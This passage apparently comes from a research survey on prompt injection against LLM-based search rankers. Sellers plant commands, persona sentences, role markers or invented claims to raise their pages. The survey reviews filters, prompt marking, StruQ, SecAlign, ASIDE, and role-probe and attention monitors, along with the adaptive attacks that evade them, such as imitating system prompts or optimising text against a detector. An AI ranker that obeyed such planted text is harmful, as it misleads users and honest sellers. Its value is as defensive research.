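The same could happen when agents write their own searches. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly before answering, warns that each search gives planted text another chance to affect the agent's plans. A buying guide on page B could lead an agent to search next for whisper motors. The ranker would receive this as an ordinary query, with no sign that a seller had influenced it. A program that rewrites queries could cause similar problems by accident, for example by dropping the designer's profession or turning it into a keyword.

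The survey doesn't measure how often planted text changes an agent's later queries. A study could compare the searches an agent writes after reading page B with and without the planted advice, then run both sets through the same ranker. This would separate the advice's effect on the agent's queries from its effect on the agent's judgement. A success rate for the final recommendation combines the two.

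## Filters and boundaries between documents and instructions

An operator can defend against planted text before the ranker answers by filtering pages, marking them as data in the prompt, training the ranker to ignore instructions in data, or changing how the model represents data tokens. Many of these defences did well in their original tests but much worse against attacks designed to get around them.

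### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses a list of attack texts that nobody has adjusted to the defence, while an adaptive attacker tries a text, sees how the defence responds and revises it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences adaptively, using search algorithms, reinforcement learning and a contest with over 500 participants. The table shows six of the defences that target prompt injection.

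| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | classifies text as clean or attacked | over 90% |
| PIGuard | classifies text as clean or attacked | 71% |
| Spotlighting | marks text by its origin | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | over 95% |
| StruQ | trains the model on separate channels for instructions and data | every case tested |
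| Meta SecAlign | trains the model to prefer replies that ignore planted instructions | 96% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Small differences between rows mean little because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark. Sellers have less time and computing power than these researchers, so the rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

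*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. For an agent running on Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one only 40, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the rise.

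*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these evaluations to search. It covers 13 benchmarks of question answering, answering from retrieved documents, and tasks with long inputs. None of the eight defences it tested both performed well on clean inputs and resisted adaptive attacks.

Ye and colleagues explain such failures by distinguishing two ways a model can resist a planted command. It can represent the page as outside data and ignore any command in it, or it can recognise the command as a familiar kind of attack. They conclude that current models mostly rely on recognition, which fails when the wording is new. Filters have the same weakness because they receive only the text, not the ranker's task.

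None of these evaluations used a ranker. The only known test of filters in a ranking pipeline comes from the product-search study by Yin and colleagues.

### Guards that read each document

A guard is a classifier that checks whether a document contains an attack. It doesn't need the query, so an operator can run it once, when a page enters the index, without slowing down searches.

Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made guard models on their seven attacks. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are large models that detect unsafe content in general. Prompt Guard 2 is a small model from Meta, with 86 million parameters, made to detect attacks on prompts. Yin and colleagues also finetuned a copy of Prompt Guard 2 on documents from 104 queries.

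They scored the guards by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacked documents that the guard catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 in percent, with equal numbers of attacked and clean documents:

| Planted text | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
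| Instruction override | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| CORE, review-style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| CORE, reasoning-style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| TAP | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| SRP | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| STS | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, and its score implies that it caught about 92% of the instruction-override texts. It caught about one in 400 of the review-style texts and none of the reasoning-style texts, the two kinds that most often reached the final recommendations. The low rate for review-style texts is understandable because an invented review contains no instruction to detect.

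The finetuned guard averaged 96.9%. Its training and test queries didn't overlap, but all seven attacks appeared in both sets. The result therefore shows that the guard recognises new texts from generators included in its training. The examples that guide CORE's generator all share one layout, a series of bold headings that ends in a recommendation. The guard may have learnt to detect that layout, which a seller could leave out. Training the guard on six attacks and testing it on the seventh would show how much it depends on patterns like this.

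The clean documents were ordinary product listings, so the test doesn't show how the guard would treat honest text written in the same style as the injected text. If page B's owner quoted a real customer who had compared five blenders, the guard couldn't verify that the customer existed.

Yin and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search algorithm a detector's confidence score as feedback, many of the texts that got through read like routine notices, with no clear attempt to override anything. A command also got past a filter after He and colleagues rewrote it as a noun phrase without imperative verbs. Prompt Guard 2 is free to download, so a seller can test a page on it before publishing. If the filter is a private finetuned copy, the seller cannot do this but can still see whether the page disappears from the results.

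Another kind of filter deletes suspicious passages and keeps the rest of the page. *MINE* (2026) does this without training, by checking how relevant each span of text is. In its adaptive test, an attacker who knew the algorithm planted two spans on the document's topic, one at each end. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on a question-answering set and in 23.20% on its long-context version. Each question took 0.52 seconds on clean text from the first set, compared with 0.39 seconds for prompt sandwiching.

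That attacker used one fixed design and did not keep revising the text, so the test was less demanding than those of Nasr and colleagues. A relevance filter might remove the override from page D, but it would probably keep an invented blender review on page B.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms if few documents carry an attack. Let *p* be the share of attacked documents, *r* the guard's recall and *f* the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags. Then:

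share of alarms that are false = (1 − *p*) × *f* / ((1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *r*)

For the instruction override, the finetuned guard's scores correspond to a recall of about 99.9% and a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. In a collection of 10,000 documents, this gives:

| Attacked documents | Attacks caught | Clean documents flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,995 | 140 | 3% |
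| 1 in 10 | 999 | 252 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 277 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 280 | 97% |

Yin and colleagues also ran the guard on the ten products that the pipeline returned for each query, a mix they describe as one attacked document to about nine clean ones. On average, 29% of the alarms were false. They attribute this to the imbalance rather than to the guard flagging too much clean text, but that ratio explains only about 20%.

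Part of the difference probably comes from attacks that failed at the retriever. When the attacked product drops out of the top ten, all ten documents in the list are clean. Averaged over both starting positions, about 84% of attacked products stayed in the top ten, so there was about one attacked document for every eleven clean ones. That raises the expected share of false alarms to about 24%.

The remaining gap implies that the guard flagged about 3.6% of the clean documents in these lists, rather than 2.8%. Results for individual attacks support this reading. False alarms made up 34% of all alarms for the override, which often dropped out at retrieval, and 25% for reasoning-style text, which rarely did. Adjusting the ratio for these dropouts gives a false-positive rate of roughly 3.6% in both cases.

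The choice of clean documents may explain the higher rate. In the balanced test, the clean documents were unedited versions of the attacked products, which the ranker had placed sixth or tenth. The pipeline lists also contain the products the ranker placed highest, whose text may match the query more closely and so look more like text written to raise a product's rank.

At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, the guard has a 31% chance of flagging at least one product in a list of ten clean ones, if its errors are independent. An operator who deleted every flagged page would remove an honest product from almost a third of such lists. A higher alarm threshold would spare some honest products but let more attacks through. Demoting flagged pages harms honest sellers less than deleting them does. Human review is another option, but it takes staff time.

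The ratio of false alarms to real injections is much worse on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about eight pages in a million, so a guard with a 2.8% false positive rate would raise about 3,500 false alarms for every real injection. Injections are probably more common in a marketplace, where a better rank brings sales.

The original Prompt Guard 2 looks more usable for detecting explicit commands because it raised no false alarms in the test. But the test included at most a few thousand clean documents, so the true false-alarm rate could still be close to one in a thousand. At that rate, the filter would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real injection on the open web.

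### Marking documents inside the prompt

If a page passes the filter, the operator's template can still mark it as data. The simplest mark is a delimiter, such as quotation marks, which Qian and colleagues' planted texts closed early. The operator can make this harder by choosing a random delimiter for each request, because the seller can't copy a string that doesn't exist yet. But the seller can still write a command that works inside the delimiters.

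With spotlighting, the operator marks the whole text, for example by inserting a special character between words or by encoding the page, and explains the mark to the model. Text inside the page can't easily escape this marking. But the method still relies on the model to follow the operator's explanation, and He and colleagues describe an attack that presents its command as urgent data the system is supposed to pass on.

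Prompt sandwiching repeats the real task after the untrusted text. RankGPT's layout already does this in its last turn, but in Yin and colleagues' test with fixed candidates, criteria hijacking still usually got products into the ranker's top five. They did not test a version without the repetition, so the repetition may have helped somewhat.

Delimiters and repetition add only a few tokens. Marks between words lengthen every passage, and a small ranker may process encoded text poorly. No known study measures how Spotlighting affects nDCG@10.

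### Training models to separate instructions from data

StruQ (structured queries) puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and finetunes the model to obey only the instruction part. Meta SecAlign uses preference training to teach the model to favor a reply that does the intended task over one that follows an instruction planted in the data. Both depend on the operator keeping reserved tokens out of documents.

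Nasr and colleagues report that most attempts by their reinforcement-learning attacker got past these defences by imitating system prompts. Their example against StruQ opens with a role declaration that names the system, adds a persona sentence describing a helpful assistant, and then gives rules for the reply. Another example, against a detector called Data Sentinel, opens with a persona sentence describing a text classifier and then redefines the categories it should use.

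A trained attack model used persona and role framing in two texts that beat real defences. The framing's effect is unknown because both texts also contain commands, and Nasr and colleagues did not test them without the persona sentences.

Training models to follow an order of authority among chat roles goes further than a two-way split. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack program that tried to make three current commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reveal secrets embedded in their prompts while their default safety settings were on. All three eventually revealed every secret, GPT-5.4 and Gemini within ten rounds. Revealing a secret is a different failure from misranking a page, so these results show only that the training doesn't create a firm barrier.

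The best recent result for training comes from RETA, a method reported by He and colleagues. It trains an agent to reason after each tool result about whether its next action serves the user's task. During training, a simulated attacker is rewarded for finding new ways to phrase attacks, which prevents the agent from learning only a few patterns. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. The operator needs an open model and a costly training run, and the agent uses extra computation to reason at every step.

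### Tagging tokens by source

The methods above add marks to the text or train the model to respect them. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the vectors that represent the tokens. In an ordinary model, the word "rank" has the same vector in the operator's instruction and on page D. In ASIDE, the software labels the tokens that are data, and the model rotates their vectors before the first layer.

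The rotation divides a token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(*x*, *y*) → (−*y*, *x*)

A pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, which makes the data version of a word easy for the model to distinguish from the instruction version. The same rotation applies to all data tokens, so the distances and angles between them stay the same. "Blender" and "smoothie" therefore have the same relation to each other on page B as in the operator's prompt.

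The seller can't forge this tag with words, because the tag depends on where the software got the text. A command on page D still receives the data rotation even if it is written to look like it came from the system.

Zverev and colleagues finetuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the data or the instruction part and checked that the model followed it only in the second case. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had only delimiters and an explanatory prompt. Performance on normal tasks stayed about the same. Averaged across models, attack success changed as follows:

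| Benchmark | Delimiters only | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attack types similar to known ones | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attack types | 45.0% | 36.0% |

An earlier method that added a learned offset to data tokens was hardly better than delimiters. ASIDE helped least against the unfamiliar attacks. The benchmarks use standard attacks, so the table doesn't show what would happen if an attacker optimised text against ASIDE.

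This design would suit a ranker because the software can always identify which tokens belong to a passage. The operator would need to modify and finetune an open model, which isn't possible with a hosted one. The operator would also have to decide whether to tag the query as an instruction or as data. A persona sentence in the query keeps its influence if the query is tagged as an instruction, but tagging it as data might make the ranker give less weight to useful guidance, such as the designer's statement about their job.

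### Why ranking answers are hard to check

In the secret-keeping test, the only defence that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each reply before it went to the user. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This worked because the operator knows the secret and can search for it. A ranker's software can check that every label appears exactly once, but a ranking that wrongly puts the coffee grinder first would still pass that check.

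Defences that compare a reply with the intended task have the same problem. In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample several answers under different system prompts and keep the one that best fits the task. This reduced attack success to nearly zero on many tasks, and each sample took about 0.6 seconds on one fast processor. They acknowledge that the method fails when the attacker's task has the same fixed set of possible answers as the real one. Ranking attacks meet this condition because the seller wants the model to output page D's label, which is always a permitted answer.

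RETA's question about the next action would probably help little for the same reason, since choosing page D is consistent with a request to choose a page. A version for rankers would have to check the *reason* for the choice, perhaps by asking the model to name the evidence in the page that answers the query. This might expose the coffee grinder, but the owner of page B could invent evidence.

### Changing the ranker

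**A separate chat role for passages.** An operator could move passages from user turns to tool turns, so that the seller's text no longer has the same role markers as the request to rank. Authority training then becomes relevant to the ranker, but the tool role is a weak boundary by itself because text in a user's style can keep most of its Userness inside tool markers. The change needs little code, but many chat templates expect a tool call before each result, so the software may have to script one. The operator would also have to measure ranking quality again.

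Pointwise ranking scores each document in a separate prompt, so text planted in one page never appears alongside rival pages. Planted instructions can still raise the page's own score, and lenient personas may too. Pointwise ranking also takes about ten times as many model calls as RankGPT's method and needs access to the model's probabilities.

Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, resisted planted commands far better than the chat models did, but Flan-T5-XL scored only 0.695 in nDCG@10 on clean documents, compared with 0.746 for Qwen3-14B, the strongest ranker that Yin and colleagues tested. Flan-T5 also needs a special prompt for listwise ranking, and the popular serving program vLLM doesn't support its architecture. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who adapts commands to it.

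Other changes to the architecture may not help. Yin and colleagues also attacked a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The attacks succeeded 85% of the time on average, about as often as against a conventional model of similar size from the same family.

### Checking claims against other sources

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data lets false claims through. To deal with them, the system needs information that the page's owner doesn't control.

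*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences that still work against adaptive attackers tend to use properties that are hard to fake, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it. For products, Yin and colleagues suggest ratings, reviews, brand reputation and sales history. Their pipeline gave the ranker only titles and bullet points, so they think their success rates may overstate what planted text can achieve in a real shop, though they did not test this. Reviews are probably the weakest of these signals, because a seller can write or buy them, while the shop records sales.

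For web pages, the software could extend Caville and colleagues' suggestion about unsupported rankings to other claims, such as page B's claim that its blender won a noise test. It should count independent owners, not pages, as support, since one seller can put the same claim on ten websites. The extra searches and model calls take time, so an operator might check only the pages near the top of the list. The model that does the checking is also exposed to prompt injection, because it reads pages written by strangers.

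Such checks also favour established products. A new blender with an honest claim and no reviews would look the same as one with an invented claim. The operator could treat missing support as neutral and penalise only contradictions, but then a seller could invent an award without penalty, because nobody else would have any reason to mention it.

Disagreement between models is easier to measure. An operator could run Flan-T5 beside a stronger ranker and inspect pages that only the stronger one puts near the top. This should catch many planted commands, since they mostly don't affect Flan-T5's rankings, but it requires a second ranking for every query. It would also flag pages that the stronger model ranked higher because it processed their content better, and it could miss a false review that misled both models.

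## Monitoring role tokens and the model's internal role signals

An operator who runs an open model can inspect its input tokens and internal activations before it outputs a ranking. A monitor could use either to detect planted text in time to act on it.

"Monitoring role tokens" can mean looking for role markers in documents, measuring how strongly persona words influence the verdict, or estimating which chat role the model attributes to each token of a page. These methods need different kinds of access to the model and catch different attacks. Other detectors track the model's attention, and researchers have tested those much more thoroughly.

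### Role markers in documents

The simplest monitor searches each page for the strings that spell the ranker's role markers. It needs only the tokeniser, so an operator can run it when a page enters the index. The operator has to compile the list of markers carefully, because many models' configurations don't declare their tool markers as special tokens, and a monitor that used only the declared tokens would miss them.

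If a system encodes pages so that their text can't produce reserved tokens, chat markers in that text won't act as role tokens, whether or not a monitor flags them. The monitor is then mostly useful for identifying who is attempting an injection. A chat marker on a page selling coffee grinders has few innocent explanations, while a programming tutorial may quote dozens. An operator could send shop pages that contain markers for review and leave tutorials alone.

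Look-alike markers would get past this search. The operator could also search for ordinary tokens whose learned vectors are close to a marker's. Such tokens worked well as substitutes for markers on three of the four models that Zhan and colleagues attacked. There is no published count of how often these tokens occur in honest pages. If one of them is common, the alarm would go off on too many honest pages to be useful.

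### The influence of persona words

Searching for persona sentences is as easy as searching for role tokens, but a match may be harmless, since a job advertisement can also begin with "You are an experienced nurse." The search can't show whether the ranker adopted the persona, so a monitor would have to measure the persona's effect inside the model.

The patching experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest where to look, because the effect of the operator's persona passes through the task instruction to the last token. *RankSteer* provides a direction to measure along, the difference in activations between good and bad personas. A monitor could combine the two:

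1. Run the operator's prompt on several hundred ordinary pages and store the activations at the instruction and the last token.
2. Project each activation onto the role direction, which gives a single number *p*, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of *p* at both places.
3. For a new page, calculate *z* = (*p* − mean) / standard deviation, and raise an alarm if *z* is large at either place.

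If *p* averages 2.0 on ordinary pages with a standard deviation of 0.5, a page with a *p* of 3.5 has a *z* of 3. One clean run is not enough for comparison, because every page changes the last token's activations somewhat. The instruction must come after the page in the prompt, because later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones.

Nobody is known to have built this monitor. *RankSteer* comes closest, since it calculates the same kind of projection for every passage and layer, but it uses the result to adjust scores. It also estimates its role direction from only five queries and three pairs of personas.

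The small effects of individual attention heads cast doubt on this kind of monitor. In the patching experiments, the best single head restored 12% of the difference between the two verdicts when patched at the last token, 6% at the persona words and 5% at the instruction, so there is no obvious head to watch. Reading the full activations avoids this problem, but full activations also reflect everything else the model has computed about the query and the page, which could easily hide a small shift. The percentages don't rule the monitor out, because they measure a head's influence on the verdict rather than how easily the signal can be read.

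Choosing which direction to monitor is also difficult. The raw role direction overlaps with the direction from "No" to "Yes", so a highly relevant page could look like a page with a planted persona. *RankSteer* removes that overlap, but a monitor that did the same might miss the part of the persona's effect that changes the verdict.

### Comparing true and perceived roles

Ye and colleagues leave it as an open question whether a gap between a text's intended role and the role that a probe measures could reveal an injection before the model answers. In a ranker, such a monitor would work like this:

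1. The operator's software records which tokens came from which page, and which role markers surround them. It should take the boundaries from its own template, as Gupta and Tembey did in a related test, because a seller could copy any string that the software searches for.
2. The ranker reads the prompt. At one middle layer, the software applies a role probe, the classifier trained on identical text in different roles, to every token of every page.
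3. For each token *t* with true role *r*, the software calculates the mismatch, *m*(*t*) = 1 − P(*r* | *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the token's activations. A page's score is the highest average of *m* over any 40 consecutive tokens.
4. The operator scores thousands of clean pages and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of them exceed it.
5. If a page exceeds the threshold, the software drops it, or deletes the suspicious stretch and ranks the page again.

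The window in step 3 matters for long pages. Suppose a tool-turn page has 400 tokens, and 40 of them form a planted command with a mismatch of 85%, while the rest have a mismatch of 10%. The page average is only 17.5%, but the highest window reaches 85%.

Deleting only the text that contains the command is better than dropping the whole page when someone other than the page's owner may have planted the command, such as a competitor writing a review. In listwise ranking, the software has to rerun the model on the whole window of passages, because the command may already have affected how the model represents the other passages.

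The probe adds little computation. With activations of 2,048 numbers and five roles, it needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, compared with billions for a model of this size. If the template puts the page before the query, as *RankSteer*'s does, the operator could run the probe once per page, at indexing time, because the page's activations don't depend on anything that follows. RankGPT's layout doesn't allow this because the query and other passages come before the page.

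The monitor's main advantage is that evading it might weaken the attack. In Ye and colleagues' agent experiment, commands almost never worked when the model's internal representation of them least resembled user text. If role confusion causes obedience, a seller who rewrites a command to lower its mismatch also makes the ranker less likely to follow it. If role confusion and obedience are only correlated, the seller may be able to lower the mismatch without making the command less effective.

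### No mismatch in a user turn

RankGPT puts every passage in a user turn, so the true role of the seller's text is "user". If a planted command also sounds like a user, the probe correctly reports "user", and the mismatch is close to zero. The attack may still work, because the request to rank is in a user turn too. The mismatch that the monitor should detect depends on the layout:

| What the planted text sounds like | Page in a tool turn | Page in a user turn |
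|---|---|---|
| A user's request | mismatch | none |
| The operator's standing prompt | mismatch | mismatch, but weak far into the prompt |
| The model's own reasoning | mismatch | mismatch |
| Ordinary product text with a false claim | none | none |

Results from Ye and colleagues give the third row some support. When they put forged reasoning in user messages, the probe gave it a 79% probability of being the model's reasoning. The figure fell to 29% after they rewrote the same arguments in a plainer style. A mismatch monitor might therefore detect some of the reasoning-style product texts that Jin and colleagues generated, if these texts resemble the ranker's reasoning closely enough.

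Moving passages to tool turns restores the mismatch for user-like commands but creates false alarms. When Ye and colleagues wrapped ordinary conversations in tool markers, the users' lines kept most of their Userness, so a mismatch monitor would probably flag most of those conversations. A shop page with customer questions, a forum thread or an interview could produce similar probe readings.

Yu and colleagues' classifier may offer a way around the problem, because it distinguishes instructions from other material within a single user message. They applied the direction behind it, without retraining, to 192 agent runs, half of which an attacker had hijacked. At the best layer, the hijacked run scored higher in 84% of random pairs of one hijacked and one resisted run. In early layers, the result was close to chance.

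But they read this signal at the last token before the agent acts. A ranking prompt always contains a genuine instruction, and a reading at the last token wouldn't show which page contained an injected one. The classifier would need retraining on document tokens. The layer also matters. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the role was readable in layers where changing it never altered the choice of tool, while the same change in layers 18 to 22 altered 82% to 98% of choices. A monitor that reads too early a layer may detect text that has no effect on the verdict.

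### The first test of role probes as detectors

In the closest test so far, from October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared Systemness in 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts per model. They used the average Systemness of up to 16 tokens from the outside content as the score, because Userness would have been uninformative in a user turn.

Gupta and Tembey report AUROC, the share of random pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt in which the attack scores higher. Chance is 0.5. Over all attacks, the role probe reached 0.707 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.770 on Gemma-4-26B. It did better on attacks that succeeded, reaching 0.822 and 0.802 respectively.

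Those figures are too low for a filter. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.822 would catch about 15% of successful attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The real scores may be distributed differently, and Gupta and Tembey set no threshold.

The test may also underestimate how well the method works. If a command makes up a tenth of the outside content, only one or two of the 16 sampled tokens are likely to fall inside it, and averaging across all 16 dilutes their signal. Gupta and Tembey call this use of Systemness exploratory. Nobody has yet reported testing Userness in tool turns as a detector, though Ye and colleagues' results most directly suggest that version.

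### Detectors that follow attention

An attention detector needs the positions of the instruction and data tokens, but not the chat role the model gives them, so it can work even when the instructions and data are both in user turns.

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach of monitoring a model's attention for signs of prompt injection. When a model is about to answer, each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. On clean input, some heads attend mostly to the operator's instruction, but under a prompt injection their attention shifts to the planted instruction. To find these heads, the researchers compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences followed by a simple command. They kept a head only if its average attention to the operator's instruction differed between the two groups by more than four times the sum of the groups'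 standard deviations.

The detector averages a focus score over the chosen heads. In the published code, the score for one head is

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

If an attention head gives 60% of its attention to the instruction and 20% to the page, its focus is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If a planted command reverses these shares, the focus falls to 0.25. An average focus below a threshold triggers an alarm.

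Hung and colleagues reported that the chosen heads work on new kinds of data without retraining. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that this holds for short prompts but not for long tool outputs. They also tested their own successor, AttnDA, which gives every head a weight instead of averaging a chosen few. The table shows AUROC averaged over five models:

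| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | AttnDA, similar training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Single tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Long agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

In the last row, Attention Tracker is close to chance. Kawasaki and Lee found that on these tasks, about 42% of one model's heads attended more to the instruction during an attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads. AttnDA's 0.94 is encouraging, but AgentDojo contributed only 51 samples, including those used for training.

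Gupta and Tembey's comparison helps explain what different detectors respond to. PIShield is a classifier trained to detect an injection from the activations of the prompt's last token.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

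Attention Tracker was better at detecting attacks that succeeded, while PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed. Models easily recognise blatant commands, which may also help them reject those commands. Successful attacks matter more for a ranker, and Attention Tracker also detected these better than the role probe did. Under the same bell-curve assumption, however, Attention Tracker's AUROC of 0.949 corresponds to catching only about half of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

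Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, train one classifier to estimate from the attention of all heads whether an injection is present, and another to estimate whether the model will follow it. The system rejects the input only if both scores are high. In a sentiment task with the baseline operator prompt, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks by itself. A detector that rejected every injection would have blocked all 322, while BASIS blocked 12.4% of them and let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of all 500 attacks. In a search system, this could keep page B in the results when a competitor's planted review has no effect.

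### Thresholds and adaptive attacks

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks if its threshold is wrong for the data. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 on a set of exam questions, meaning it ranked every attack above every clean input, but it missed 69% of the attacks at the threshold used. An operator would have to calibrate the threshold on ranking prompts.

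The same study tested an adaptive attack, which used gradients to choose tokens that would both evade the detector and make the model obey. The attack changed only the text between the page's content and the command, and the detector missed 66% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on the other. Every text that evaded the detector also made the model do the attacker's task, which weakens the hope that role mismatch and obedience are correlated. The test used only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and no one has run it against role probes.

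BASIS held up better against adaptive attacks. In the hardest of four tests, the share of successful attacks it caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3%, and 24% of all attempts both succeeded against the model and got past the defence. It caught every successful attack in the other three tests. Each test had only 50 samples, all from one task and one model.

These attackers could use the model's gradients or the detector's scores, which a seller facing a private monitor wouldn't have.

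### Attention in a ranking prompt

A ranker is supposed to attend to the page it prefers, so a focus score might flag page A simply because it is the best result. The planted text that Sun, Kong and colleagues studied worked by redirecting attention, but a legitimate page that answers the query well could draw attention in the same way. None of the tests above covers this problem.

A ranking monitor would therefore have to compare attention across sentences within a page. The query explains attention to the sentence with the measured noise level, but not to a sentence about how to rank. In pointwise ranking, the operator could also compare the page with others that received similar scores, though neither approach is known to have been tested.

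Memory could be a bigger problem than time. Kawasaki and Lee measured a delay of only a few milliseconds, but storing the attention of every token raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The extra memory grows with the square of the input's length, so twice as many tokens would add roughly 32 GB instead of 8. Detection needs only the last token's attention, so software that stored only that could avoid most of the increase. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an attention tracker was tested on the smaller Gemma-2-9B because running it on Gemini models would have required too much computation.

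### Access, delay and blind spots

| Monitor | Access needed | Delay per page | Pages that quote prompts or dialogue | False claims without a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role markers | tokeniser | almost none, at indexing | flags every quoted marker | misses them |
| Persona influence | activations | small, once the operator has stored the clean runs | untested; a quoted persona may register | probably misses them |
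| Role mismatch | activations at one layer | small; another model call for flagged pages | probably frequent false alarms in tool turns | misses them unless they imitate another role |
| Attention | attention of many heads | milliseconds, plus memory | untested in ranking | probably misses them, or flags them for the wrong reason |

The last three monitors require the operator to run the model or the provider to offer the measurements. An operator who uses a closed ranker could run a monitor on a separate open model, but this would only show how the open model processes the page, not how the ranker does.

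The closest evidence on false alarms comes from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which tested defences on 1,000 real office emails. Many contained quoted messages and ordinary requests such as "please send the report". Two detectors that compare a model's activations before and after it reads outside text flagged 4.0% and 5.7% of the emails, while a text classifier flagged none. The detectors' rates were close to the 5% their designers had aimed for, so quoted requests evidently did not cause many extra false alarms. But both rates are slightly higher than the finetuned guard's rate in the product-search study, which was already high enough to affect many honest sellers.

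Monitoring role signals can't detect false claims, however well the monitor is calibrated. If page B invents a noise test, the model correctly represents the claim as document text, and the ranker attends to it because it answers the query. Every internal signal can look normal while the ranking is wrong. Gupta and Tembey also cite a benchmark of web agents in which detectors did much worse on attacks with no explicit instruction.

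### An experiment on rankers

Researchers could settle whether this kind of monitoring works by planting matched texts in the same pages and recording both the rank and the internal signals. They would add one of these texts to an otherwise identical page, with the same length and position:

| Added text | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A neutral product sentence | no alarm |
| A persona sentence addressed to the ranker, with no command | alarm if the page rises |
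| A command with no claimed speaker | alarm if the page rises |
| The same command, declared to be from the user | alarm if the page rises |
| The same command, quoted as an example of spam | no alarm if the rank stays the same |
| A customer's question and the shop's answer | no alarm |
| An invented noise-test result | recorded separately, as a test of the blind spot |

The rankers should include Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which follow planted commands often enough to give a clear signal, and at least one current open model. Each would rank both pointwise and listwise, with passages in user turns in one run and in tool turns in another. Comparing the two placements would show whether moving passages creates a usable mismatch and how much it lowers nDCG@10 on clean pages.

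All the monitors would be tested on the same runs as two baselines, a text filter such as Prompt Guard 2 and a classifier that uses only length and position. Gupta and Tembey cite a case in which such surface features could explain an injection probe's near-perfect score. A role monitor has no practical value unless it beats both baselines.

The researchers would set each threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate before looking at any attacks. Measuring that rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 10,000 clean pages. The top hundred candidates for each of the 97 TREC queries from 2019 and 2020 would provide 9,700, although candidates for the same query are not independent. Pages that quote prompts or dialogue need a separate sample, because an ordinary collection contains too few of them to affect the overall rate.

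Next, an adaptive attacker would see the page's rank and the monitor's score and revise the text to improve both. A second attacker would see only the rank, as a real seller would. If the first attacker can lower the mismatch while the page keeps rising, evading the monitor does not conflict with ranking well.

As a final step, the researchers would test whether the model's internal role signal caused pages to rise. They would shift the activations of the planted tokens in those pages towards their true role and check whether the pages fell back, using random shifts of equal size as a control. The control is essential because in Mogford's attempt on a chat model, random changes reduced the attack's success as much as targeted ones.

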